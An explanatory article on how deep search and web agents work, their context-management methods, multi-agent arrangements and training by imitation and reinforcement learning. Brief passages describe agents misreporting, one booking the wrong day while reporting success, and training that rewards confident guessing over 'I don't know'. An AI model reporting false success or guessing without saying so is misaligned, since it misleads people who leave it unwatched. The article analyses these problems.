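# Deep search agents and autonomous web agents: how they work, how fast they have improved, and how reliable they are

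## What are deep search agents and web agents, and where did they come from?

Deep search agents and web agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on the internet over many steps, largely without human help. A deep search agent answers a hard question by searching and reading web pages, sometimes hundreds of them. A web agent operates websites on a person's behalf by clicking, typing and submitting forms, so it can book an appointment or place an order. Both grew out of research published between 2020 and 2023, and companies began to offer them to the public in late 2024 and 2025. By late 2026 a single product often does both and also writes software.

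### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own, it can use only what it learned in training. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the consequences: no access to recent events or the current date, a tendency to make up facts, and poor arithmetic.

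A tool call gets around these limits. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as the name of a search engine followed by a query. Software outside the model detects the request, runs the search and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. An agent is a language model that makes such calls in a loop, choosing each action after receiving the result of the last one, until it finishes or something stops it.

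The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and limits. Much of an agent's behaviour depends on it. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports that web tasks finish 1.9 times as fast as with the company's previous model, and credits the gain partly to the new model and partly to changes in the harness.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that, at each step $t$, receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ based on its context, $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which contains everything it has seen and done so far. The full record of a run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, is called a trajectory. A trajectory grows with every step, so a long one can outgrow the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can consider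 at once.

### Four kinds of agent

The kinds of agent are easiest to tell apart by what they deliver. A deep search agent delivers a short answer that someone can check. Suppose a person remembers only a children's book's plot, its decade, and that its illustrator later designed postage stamps. The agent may have to read fifty pages to find the title, but it returns only the title, which the person can quickly check by looking at the book.

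A deep research agent searches in the same way and then writes a long report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) suggests an everyday use, a personalised report on the best commuter bike. The quality of such a report depends on what it covers, how the agent weighs conflicting reviews and whether the cited pages support the sentences that cite them, so checking a single fact can't show whether the report is correct.

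A web agent's product is a change in the state of a website. OpenAI's demonstrations of Astra include making an appointment at the motor vehicle office, a task that is complete when the office's system has the booking. A code agent reads, edits and runs software through files and a command line to produce working software. For example, the owner of a small online shop might ask one to find out why the checkout adds the delivery charge twice and fix it.

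The names are less settled than this division suggests. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), reserves "deep search" for the repeated gathering of information and "deep research" for systems that also organise it into a structured report. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues), by contrast, calls any agent that keeps sending queries until it arrives at an answer a deep research agent. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) describes a single system with one mode for short answers and another for reports. For a short answer, the system runs a single loop of thoughts and searches. For a report, a planner draws up an outline and collects evidence, then a writer drafts the chapters in parallel and joins them.

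### How agents differ from retrieval-augmented generation

Language models could consult documents before there were agents of this sort. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the older method its name, usually shortened to RAG. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each one into a vector, a list of numbers that allows a computer to compare texts by meaning. For each question, the system computed a vector in the same way, picked out the few passages that matched best (five or ten during training) and handed them to a language model together with the question. In one of the two versions that they tested, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages $z$:

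$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The better a passage matches the question, the more it counts towards the answer. The method worked well for its time, giving exactly the expected answer to 44.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a standard test of factual questions. The best model in the comparison that answered from memory alone scored 36.6%. The developers could also update the information the method used by replacing the collection of passages, without retraining the model.

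But a RAG system searches only once, before the model starts writing, and uses the question itself as the query. That is enough when a single passage holds the answer, but it is of little use for a question such as "Which town is the birthplace of the architect who designed the hall where this symphony premiered?" The system would have to find the hall first, then the architect, then the town. With only one search, it cannot use what it has just learned to decide what to look for next, or try again if the search returns nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues describe a RAG model as passively consuming whatever the search returns. A table in a second survey titled *Deep Research* (2025) contrasts RAG, which has a fixed workflow and a narrow set of actions, with agents, which have a flexible workflow, a broad set of actions and a long horizon.

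### From a text browser to commercial products

The first system in this line that resembles today's agents is *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a text summary of its current state, including the question and the part of the page at its cursor, and had to reply with one command: search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage or stop. It could take up to 100 actions. The passages it quoted became the references for its answer. The developers required these references so that human raters could check claims against their sources without researching the subject themselves.

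People preferred the best version's answers to those of humans using the same browser in 56% of comparisons, and to the highest-voted answer on Reddit in 69%. However, that version drafted 64 answers to each question and kept the one ranked highest by a second model trained on human preferences, so a user who ran the system once could expect worse answers.

A year later, ReAct needed no special training. Yao and colleagues showed a large Google model between one and six worked examples in which a person alternated written thoughts with actions, and the model followed the same pattern. A thought adds a line to the context, such as a plan or a remark that the last search didn't help, without changing anything in the outside world. The model can use it when choosing its next action. For questions about facts, the model had three actions: look up a Wikipedia article, find a phrase in it, and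 finish with an answer.

The results were mixed. On questions that require two or more Wikipedia articles, ReAct gave the exact answer 27.4% of the time, slightly less often than the same model reasoning step by step without search (29.4%). It did better at checking whether a claim was true, scoring 60.9% against 56.3%. The researchers found a clearer difference when they read 50 failed runs of each method by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without search and none of the failures with it. But 23% of ReAct's failures followed from searches that found nothing useful, and in others the model kept repeating the same thought and action. The researchers capped runs at seven steps because more steps brought no improvement.

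Toolformer addressed a different problem, how a model could learn for itself when calling a tool is useful. Schick and colleagues had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran every call, and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict by a set margin. They then trained the model on the text with those calls included. The trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), beat a version of GPT-3 about 25 times its size at filling in missing facts. In these tests, the researchers limited the model to one call per input because they feared it would otherwise get stuck in a loop of calls. It therefore could not use the result of one call to choose the next.

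Commercial products combined these lines of work and allowed much longer runs. Google added Deep Research to its Gemini assistant in December 2024. OpenAI previewed a web agent called Operator in January 2025, as GDN Online's *OpenAI launches new AI tool to facilitate research tasks* recounts, and released its own deep research on February 2. The search company Perplexity launched its Deep Research later that month, and Anthropic gave its assistant Claude a Research mode in April. OpenAI said its system took between 5 and 30 minutes per report and had learned to plan, search and backtrack through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on difficult browsing tasks. The company also acknowledged that the system could have trouble telling authoritative information from rumour and was poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence was a bad guide to how often it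 was right.

These companies did not release their models' weights (the trained parameters), but other developers published more. In June 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI described how it had trained Kimi-Researcher. Later that year MiroMind released MiroThinker and Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch, both with weights that anyone can download. Smaller open systems have followed, including an agent from Chen and colleagues with only 4 billion parameters. They note that a single attempt at a question during training often requires hundreds of searches, far more than the seven steps at which ReAct stopped.

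### How the kinds are merging

In February 2025, OpenAI expected that deep research, which could look things up, and Operator, which could act, would be combined. That July, it gave deep research a visual browser as part of a combined product, ChatGPT agent. In September 2026, Astra brought these abilities together in a single model, which OpenAI presents as able to fill in online forms, research a subject and draft a summary, and build a website and check that its features work. The four kinds of agent are now more useful for classifying tasks than products.

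The leading products in late 2026 include those that run on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both are available in ChatGPT Work, in the coding product Codex and to outside developers, with Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Anthropic's counterparts, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), before their release the models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means translating it into a form a computer can check line by line.

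Everyday use lags behind such feats. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that computer-operating agents began with a trial version from Anthropic in 2024, and that most people still don't routinely use them.

### Capable on average, and left alone

How much work people can safely hand over to the agents is less clear than what the agents can do at their best. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, according to OpenAI, agents complete without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75% of the harder programming tasks in one category. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI in scientific work up to June 2026, found a sharp boundary between reliable assistance and unreliable autonomy. The systems do well when a task is structured and something outside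 the model can check the result. On other tasks, they can produce code that runs without error but implements the wrong method, and more automation can make such failures harder to see.

Besides being capable on average, a web agent trusted to run unwatched for hours has to behave consistently, warn the user when it is likely to be wrong, and keep its mistakes small. An average success rate doesn't show whether it does these things. Suppose two agents each make 90 of 100 appointments correctly. One fails on the same ten awkward websites every time, reports that it could not finish, and leaves no partial bookings. The other fails on random sites, where it books the wrong day and reports success. A person watching the screen could work with either agent, but someone who leaves it alone for an afternoon can work only with the first.

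## How does a deep search agent work through a question?

A deep search agent reasons, searches and reads in a loop until it has an answer or runs out of steps. Each round adds text to the model's context, and much of the engineering in these systems is meant to manage its growth.

### The loop

The loop is essentially ReAct's. Let $q$ be the question. At step $t$ the model draws a piece of reasoning $r_t$ and an action $a_t$ from a probability distribution, and the tool returns an observation $o_t$:

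$$(r_t, a_t) \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid q,\; r_1, a_1, o_1,\; \ldots,\; r_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the model with trained parameters $\theta$, which gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Everything to the right of the bar is the context, so an early mistake remains there and can influence every later step. Because the model draws at random from the distribution, two runs on the same question can take different paths. A setting called temperature controls how random these draws are. *HybridResearcher* (2026) used a temperature of 0.6 for one family of models and 1.0 for another, and stopped any run after 300 turns or an hour.

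Most searches need only two tools, one to search and one to read pages. In *HybridResearcher*, the search tool returns the five documents that best match a query, each with its address and a short snippet, and the fetch tool returns the full text of one document. *Traverse* (Ma, Aster and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent from Peking University and ByteDance that sends its page-reading tool a question and one or more web addresses. The tool returns a summary that answers the question. This keeps long pages out of the agent's context, but the agent never sees what the summary leaves out.

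The harness also gives the agent written instructions. The prompt in *RECAP* (2026) includes instructions to explain before each call what the agent has learned and why the next call is useful, and to write short queries built from the most distinctive clues.

### A question in six steps

Suppose someone asks an agent this question (the people and places are invented): "A novelist who had trained as a veterinarian set her second novel in a town that lost its railway station in the 1960s. The novel won a regional prize and has a painting by her brother on the cover. When did the brother have his first solo exhibition?"

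1. The agent lists the clues and searches for a novelist who trained as a veterinarian and won a regional prize for her second novel. One result is a profile of Ellen Marsh, who fits all of that.
2. It opens the page of Marsh's publisher to check the cover. The cover is a photograph, and the biography mentions that Marsh was an only child. The agent drops her.
3. Instead of looking for another veterinarian, it builds a new query around the rarest clue, a painter whose work appears on his sister's novel. This is query reformulation. The search turns up a gallery's page about Daniel Orme.
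4. The gallery's page mentions that Orme's sister Ruth treated farm animals before writing *The Salt Road*, her second novel, set in the town of Carrick Mill. It gives 1987 as the year of Orme's first solo exhibition.
5. The agent now has a possible answer, but it hasn't checked the station or the prize. It searches for both. A local history site dates the station's closure to 1964, and the prize's list of winners includes *The Salt Road*.
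6. It looks for a second source for the exhibition and finds a museum catalogue that lists a solo show in another city in 1985. On rereading the gallery's page, it finds that 1987 was Orme's first show at that gallery. It answers 1985 and cites the catalogue.

An agent that stopped after the fourth step would have found the right man but given the wrong year. Cross-checking took two more steps in this example, and it can take dozens on a harder question because each clue may need its own search.

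### Deciding to stop

The agent ends a run by calling a tool. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), the tool is named "finish" and takes an answer and an explanation. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), the agent is also prompted to give its sources and its confidence as a percentage. The basic loop doesn't require the agent to check its answer first, so it can finish too early.

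Ma and colleagues add a check by dividing the work into three states. In the first, the agent turns the question into a list of criteria, usually one for each clue and one for the format of the answer. It keeps the question's vague wording so that it doesn't turn a guess into a requirement. In the second, it searches and proposes an answer. In the third, it acts as a verifier, looks for evidence on each criterion, and either passes the answer or sends it back with a list of unmet criteria. When the search resumes, the agent also receives its earlier answers and the reasons they failed. However, the verifier is the same model, so it may misread a page the same way twice.

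Some runs end before the agent calls the finish tool. In *Search More, Think Less* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026), most of the failed runs ended only because the agent had used up its allowed steps.

Once a deep research agent has enough evidence, it has to write a report, so it must keep the address of each page with the facts it found there. Graders check these reports against lists of requirements. DRACO, a test of 100 research tasks from Perplexity, covers factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citation quality. A language model does the grading. According to Anthropic's system card (a technical report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the choice of grading model can move scores by 10 to 25 points but doesn't change the order of the systems.

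### Why memory runs out

Everything the tools return goes into the context. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, each search returned five results, and the researchers cut each one to the first 512 tokens of the document. One search therefore added up to

$$5 \times 512 = 2{,}560 \text{ tokens},$$

and 30 searches added up to 76,800. That is about three-fifths of the 128,000-token context window in *Search More, Think Less*, before the agent opens a single page or writes any reasoning. Cutting the results shorter would save space but hide more answers. Even at 512 tokens, for 13.5% of the questions the cut removed the answer from every document known to contain it.

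A larger window helps only up to a point. According to *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a search agent for medical questions, reasoning over many steps gets sharply worse as the context approaches its limit. The developers also found that the context often overflowed because the agent had settled on a poor plan early and kept adding useless searches to it. In the run above, that would mean checking one novelist after another and never turning to the painter.

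Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Although the model has a context window of a million tokens, the harness compacted the context, replacing it with a shorter version, whenever it reached 200,000 tokens.

### Ways to make room

The most common remedy is to have a model summarise the context when it reaches a set length, so that the agent can continue from the summary. In *RECAP*, the agent then receives the original task, the summary and its last few steps in full, along with a note that "another agent" did the earlier work. A summary can lose a detail that later matters. For example, if it records that the gallery gives 1987 as the year of Orme's first exhibition but omits the words "at this gallery", the agent has no reason to reread the page. Repeated summaries make this worse, since each one condenses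 the last.

Folding is more selective. The agent replaces a finished group of steps with a short record of the outcome and leaves the rest of the context unchanged. The two steps spent on Ellen Marsh might become "Marsh ruled out: no brother". The agent may fold too soon, before it can tell which details it will need. *LongSeeker* (2026), which describes an agent trained to manage its own context, reports that the agent removes material cautiously, probably because irrelevant information is hard to recognise early in a search.

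In a cruder method, the harness deletes all the tool calls and results once the context passes a threshold, and the agent starts again from the question with its remaining budget. The agent loses every fact it has found and may repeat searches that have already failed, but it also escapes a bad plan. In *QuarkMedSearch*, this method raised the BrowseComp score from 47.0% to 57.6%.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) compares these methods on BrowseComp with the same model, Qwen3.5-397B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Context rot is the decline in a model's performance as its context fills up.

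| Method | Correct answers | Average tool calls | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 35.0% | 21.7 | 0.0% |
| Keeping only the latest results | 43.8% | 40.5 | 4.2% |
| Discarding | 44.6% | 40.8 | 17.0% |
| Summarising at a set length | 46.6% | 57.7 | 38.0% |
| Folding | 54.0% | 57.4 | 30.4% |

Every method let the agent search for longer, which accounts for some of the gain. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) similarly found that methods that led to more steps also scored higher on 200 BrowseComp questions. But folding was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than summarising with almost the same number of tool calls, so what the agent keeps matters too.

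The last column also shows a difference in how runs failed. With no management, every run produced an answer, and 65% of the answers were wrong. With summarising, about 15% of runs gave a wrong answer and 38% ended without any answer. For someone who can't easily check the result, the drop in wrong answers may be more useful than the rise in accuracy.

The gains are smaller on harder questions. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), discarding combined with a check of the final answer added 14 points on BrowseComp, but 6.8 points on a new test with more complex questions. Even with both methods, the model tested answered only 16.8% of the new test's questions correctly.

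### Notes that survive a reset

Ma and colleagues combine a full reset with notes that the agent writes for itself. They call the operation sealing, and the agent chooses when to do it. After each tool call, the harness displays how many tokens and turns remain. If $h_k$ is the history of the current segment of the run and $m_k$ the notes it began with, then the new notes and the new context are

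$$m_{k+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid q, h_k, m_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = q \oplus m_{k+1},$$

where $\oplus$ means placing one text after the other. The next segment begins with only the question and the notes. A template asks the agent to separate verified facts from conflicting and partial ones, and to list its dead ends, the leads it hasn't tried and the first thing to do next.

In one run, the agent was looking for a Japanese baseball player and assumed he was on the Rakuten Eagles' current roster. After repeated failures it wrote, "I'm running in circles. Let me try a completely different approach." It sealed its notes, including the failed assumption, then searched the club's former players and found the right man. In another run, it checked Polish army officers one at a time until the reset, then used its reasons for rejecting them to write a single query that combined war service, rank,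 award and place of burial.

On 185 BrowseComp questions, the agent scored 65.2% when it chose when to seal and 55.0% when the harness summarised automatically once the context window was 90% full. The first seal typically came after 67 turns, and the first automatic summary after 217. Runs with automatic summaries averaged only 112 turns, so many must have ended before any summary. Runs with sealing lasted nearly twice as long, and the extra searching probably explains some of the ten-point difference.

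Details the agent leaves out of its notes are hard to recover. A second tool can retrieve more detail from the segment just before the reset, but not from earlier ones. The agent also carries any false "verified fact" into the next segment, without the page that might have shown it was wrong.

OpenAI introduced another approach as an experiment with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the coding product Codex, Astra can keep notes across context windows without repeatedly compressing them into one summary, and it can still search the earlier windows. If the notes omit a test result, Astra can look it up in the original output. Less information is permanently lost, but the agent has to search for the missing detail and may not detect that anything is missing. OpenAI described the feature as useful for long coding sessions, where a summary may leave out why an earlier fix failed.

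### Several searches at once

An agent can also save time by sending out several queries in one step. The system in *Search More, Think Less* first splits the question into related but partly independent subtasks. For the question about the novelist, one subtask might be to find veterinarians who became writers, and another to find painters with a novelist sister. The agent works in parallel on the subtasks that are ready, and every five steps it revises its plan and rechecks which subtasks still depend on others. If the context fills up, it revises the plan again, deletes everything before the new plan and continues.

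With a limit of 100 steps, the parallel system averaged 60.4 steps per BrowseComp question and answered about 44% correctly. MiroThinker, which makes one call at a time, took 206 steps and scored 41.2%. The parallel system made 3.5 tool calls per step, or about 211 per question, so it did roughly as much searching as MiroThinker in less than a third of the steps. This reduced the time spent waiting and the amount of reasoning written between calls.

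Returning more results for each query also helped. Raising the number from four to eight increased accuracy from 43.8% to 47.0% with a limit of 300 steps, and further increases brought smaller gains. The drawback is again memory, because each step now returns several sets of results and the context window fills in fewer steps. Queries sent together also can't build on each other's results, so sending them together works better early in a search, when the agent has several guesses to test, than when each fact depends on the last.

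### Several agents on one question

A system can also give each part of the work to a separate agent with its own context window. Usually, a coordinator agent divides up the question, assigns the parts to subagents, and combines their reports. The coordinator's context then holds a few short reports instead of every page the subagents read.

Anthropic tested three ways of arranging multiple agents with Claude Mythos 5. In the simplest, a coordinator with no search tools starts subagents and waits for all of them to return, so each round lasts as long as its slowest subagent. In the second, a fixed team of three, five or ten agents, one of them the leader, works on the whole question and exchanges messages. In the third, the leader can start subagents at any time and continues searching while they work. These subagents receive only the leader's instructions, not the original question, but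 they keep their context from one job to the next.

A single agent scored 88.0% on BrowseComp, and the third arrangement scored 93.3%. This cut the share of questions answered wrong by almost half, from 12.0% to 6.7%. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, also improved, from 84.3% to 88.5%, according to figures collected by R&D World.

Teams were also faster overall. Anthropic calculated that ten agents worked 2.7 times as fast as one, mostly because of gains on hard questions. On questions that earlier Claude models had usually answered correctly, the team was typically slower than a single agent, because coordination took more time than it saved. The teams also used more tokens as they grew, and the third arrangement had no limit on the number of subagents. The comparison therefore shows how much extra computation can help when several agents share it, but not whether a team would beat one agent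 given the same amount of computation.

A coordinator doesn't always help. In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 200 BrowseComp questions to DeepSeek-v4-Flash, an open model from China. A single agent scored 56.2%, and so did a coordinator with subagents. With a smaller model, though, adding a coordinator raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%.

In the study's own system, two agents work separately on the whole question, without a coordinator, and share notes through a common store. Whenever an agent's context reaches 64,000 tokens, a small model condenses it into a note on what the agent has established, tried and ruled out. The other agent can read the note and, if it looks useful, ask a specific question about the full record behind it. With DeepSeek's model, the pair scored 71.2%. Its budget was somewhat larger, at 150 rounds for each agent, compared with 100 for each subagent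 and 50 for the coordinator in the rival system. That difference seems too small to explain the 15-point gap, though the study didn't test it separately. In larger teams of identical agents, the benefit to each member levelled off at about five agents.

Shared notes can save an agent a lot of repeated work. In one case, an agent had to find out when a certain nineteenth-century shop in Shanghai was founded. It consulted a teammate's notes, which didn't contain the answer but included a list of six shops, the objections to each, and a suggestion to look for a dealer in foreign cloth. The agent followed that suggestion and found a shop founded in 1853, the correct year.

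The same notes can also lead an agent to a wrong answer. Another question asked for a historic building that met eight conditions. The team's notes on a Texas prison farm recorded that the nearby city had the wrong population and that the farm probably didn't fit. They also described the farm as the only confirmed match for one unusual clue, about a contributor whose father had taught at a university. The agent that read the notes explained away the failed conditions and gave the prison farm as its answer, with 65% confidence. The correct answer was Fort Henry. Hu and colleagues suggest marking each candidate in the notes as active or ruled out, and blocking any final answer that has failed a firm condition.

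## How are models trained to search and act over many steps?

Developers usually turn a general language model into a search agent in three stages. First, they make a large set of hard questions with known answers. Then they have stronger agents work through the questions and train the new model to imitate the successful runs, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Finally, the model attempts questions itself, and reinforcement learning makes the actions it took in successful runs more likely. In the last two stages, a run counts as successful mainly if its final answer is right, which makes the training easy to automate but also teaches the model to guess.

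### Making questions that need a search

Writing such questions by hand is slow and expensive, so developers have language models write most of them. *SearchArt* starts from obscure people, places and works, because a model might answer questions about famous ones from memory. An agent searches the web for facts about each one and links them in a graph. A program then selects parts of the graph with long chains, many branches and scattered sources. A language model turns each part into a question, replacing names, dates and places with vaguer descriptions.

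The earlier question about the novelist and her brother could have come from such a process. It would start with Daniel Orme and the year of his first exhibition, then link him to his sister Ruth, Ruth to her novel *The Salt Road*, and the novel to Carrick Mill, whose station closed in 1964. It would then remove the names and change "1964" to "the 1960s".

Questions made this way can be too easy, ambiguous or wrong, so *SearchArt* filters them. A model first tries each question several times without tools, and a single right answer usually rules the question out. The same model then tries the remaining questions with search, and those it solves in at most half of its attempts go to a stronger agent. The developers discard any question that the stronger agent never solves, which removes broken questions but also sound ones that no available agent can solve.

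Even a complicated question may have an easy way in. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, describe four kinds of shortcut, which the novelist question can illustrate:

- A single clue may be enough. If only one novelist ever trained as a veterinarian, the agent can ignore everything else.
- One page may cover several clues. A festival biography of Ruth might mention her training, her prize and her brother's painting.
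- The question may contain something to search for directly. The name "Carrick Mill" would lead straight to the novel.
- The model may remember the answer from its training and search only to confirm it.

The cheapest route therefore determines how hard a question is. Let $P$ be any set of clues that is enough to identify the answer. Let $M(P)$ be the smallest number of searches that can gather the evidence for those clues, and $d(P)$ the length of the longest chain in which each search depends on the result of the one before. An agent that relies only on evidence needs at least

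$$\min_{P}\; \max\{M(P),\, d(P)\}$$

searches. The minimum covers every sufficient set of clues, including sets the question's author never considered. Adding a ninth clue makes no difference to this minimum if two of the first eight already give the answer away cheaply.

For the same reason, a long search doesn't prove that a question is hard. In OpenSeeker, a public dataset, successful runs averaged 50.2 searches, but the right answer first appeared after an average of only 2.5 rounds. In 20% of those runs, the model named the answer before any source had shown it.

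Deng and colleagues write questions by combining clues that reveal little individually, taking them from different sources and blurring exact values, so that "1863" becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century". A strong agent then tries to answer each draft question, and the system revises any that the agent solves too easily. To test these questions, they trained the same model on several sets of 3,000 runs. With existing datasets, raising the average from 30 searches per run to 100 increased the BrowseComp score from 55.7% to 60.7%. With their own questions, also at 100 searches per run, the score was 63.9%. Removing shortcuts from the questions therefore seems to add to the benefit of longer runs, though the question sets also differed in other ways.

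Blurring a clue can make it fit more than one answer. Of the drafts that the strong agent couldn't solve at first, only 72% had a unique answer in a manual check, rising to 90% after revision. Training on the remaining 10% could penalise a model for a correct answer.

### Imitating good runs

For fine-tuning, *SearchArt* ran several teacher models on each question and kept the runs whose answers another model judged correct. It discarded runs that had fewer than 3 or more than 100 turns, had over 20% of their tool calls fail, or contained repetitive reasoning. Fine-tuning then raises the probability that the student model writes what the teacher wrote at each point in the run. This teaches the student to format tool calls, reword failed queries and decide which page to open.

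Imitation alone can improve a model substantially. Deng and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning and raised its BrowseComp score from 62.9% to 83.3%, close to its teacher's 84.4%. Those scores were measured with context management. Without it, their three model sizes gained between 5.3 and 18.9 points.

However, selecting runs by their final answer keeps lucky guesses and drops any run in which the teacher searched well, found too little and admitted it. As a result, none of the thousands of runs the student trains on end in "I don't know".

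### Reinforcement learning on whole runs

Many search agents learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model attempts the same question several times, and a judge gives each run $i$ a reward $R_i$, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then calculates each run's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

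$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose two of eight runs are right. The mean reward is $2/8 = 0.25$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$, so

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} = +1.73, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} = -0.58.$$

Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in the two right runs and lowers it for the six wrong ones. To stop one lucky group from changing the model too much, the method maximises, for each token,

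$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds $\rho$ between the two limits. *SearchArt* sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.28, so a token in a right run brings no further benefit once its probability has risen by 28%.

A correct run counts for more when correct runs are rare. If one run in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven are right, each of them gets +0.38. The model learns only from questions it gets right in some runs and wrong in others, because every advantage is zero when all eight runs are right or all eight are wrong.

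### One reward for a hundred steps

Every token in a run receives the same advantage. If an agent writes an excellent query at step 40, opens the right page at step 41, but misreads a date at step 98 and ends with a wrong answer at step 100, all 100 steps get −0.58, including the excellent query. In a run that ends with a right answer, even the dead ends get +1.73. Good steps should appear more often in runs with right answers, so training still works on average, but a single run gives little evidence about which steps were good. Researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem.

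Process rewards add marks for how the agent worked. In *SearchArt*, the total is

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{format}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{turn}},$$

where the two $\lambda$ values set how much each extra mark counts. The format reward is 1 if every tool call in the run is valid and 0 otherwise. The turn reward is highest for runs of moderate length and falls towards −1 for very short or very long ones. The developers describe these rewards as step-by-step feedback, but each is a single number for the whole run. They can discourage broken tool calls and endless loops, but they can't show which search found the crucial page. The trained model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 70.1% on BrowseComp, a result that reflects the questions and fine-tuning as well as the rewards.

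Long runs can also make training unstable. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, blame three things: runs that fill the context window before they reach an answer and so earn nothing, old search results that get in the way of new reasoning, and a reward that gives little reason to keep searching. They doubled the context limit to 128,000 tokens, kept only the five latest tool results in full, and added a bonus for effort:

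$$R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005\,N,\; 0.15) \times R_{\text{acc}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tool calls and $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for the answer, at most 0.9. A fully correct answer after 30 or more calls earns an extra 0.135, but a wrong answer earns no bonus regardless of how many calls were made. *SAAS* (2026) instead describes a reward that deducts points for unnecessary searches, also only when the answer is fully correct.

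Nong and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters and tested it on three sets of search questions:

| Version | xbench-DeepSearch | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% | 87.6% |
| Full method | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% | 99.9% |
| Context limit of 64,000 tokens | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 67.0% |
| All tool results kept | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% | 96.0% |

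The full method gained 8.7, 3.9 and 2.1 points on the three tests. Without either of the two memory changes, the model scored lower on all three after training than before. With the shorter context limit, so many runs ended early that the reward fell almost to zero. All three trained versions used the effort bonus, so the comparison doesn't show how much the bonus contributed.

### Training on an agent's own research

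An agent's old runs can also become training material. In *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model to examine 1,000 failed runs. It linked 61.6% of the errors to poor handling of long texts, such as failing to connect facts from two pages the agent had already found. Ordinary reinforcement learning did little to fix this, probably because successful runs tend to be short.

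The researchers therefore turned the runs into reading exercises. After a brief period of reinforcement learning, they replaced the snippets and summaries in each run with the full text of the pages, which produced contexts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. The model had to answer the original question from this text, without tools. For failed runs, they added useful excerpts from a successful run on the same question, so that the text included the evidence as well as the pages that had misled the agent. They then resumed training on live searches. The exercises also make credit assignment easier, since the reward depends only on how the model reads a fixed set of pages.

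With the same total number of reinforcement learning steps, the average score on three research tests rose from 37.9% to 41.5% for a 9-billion-parameter model and from 33.8% to 35.4% for a 4-billion-parameter one. These gains are modest, and the larger model's 2.2-point improvement on BrowseComp was less than the spread between repeated tests. Its behaviour changed more clearly. It opened 21.3 pages per question instead of 11.3, and the share of near-duplicate searches fell from 23.7% to 18.1%. Leaving out the failed runs reduced the larger model's average score to 40.2%.

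### Why training rewards guessing

If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Search agents still have an incentive to guess when their searches find nothing.

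GRPO passes the incentive on to the agent. If one of the six wrong runs in the worked case had ended with "I don't know", it would have received an advantage of −0.58, the same as an invented answer.

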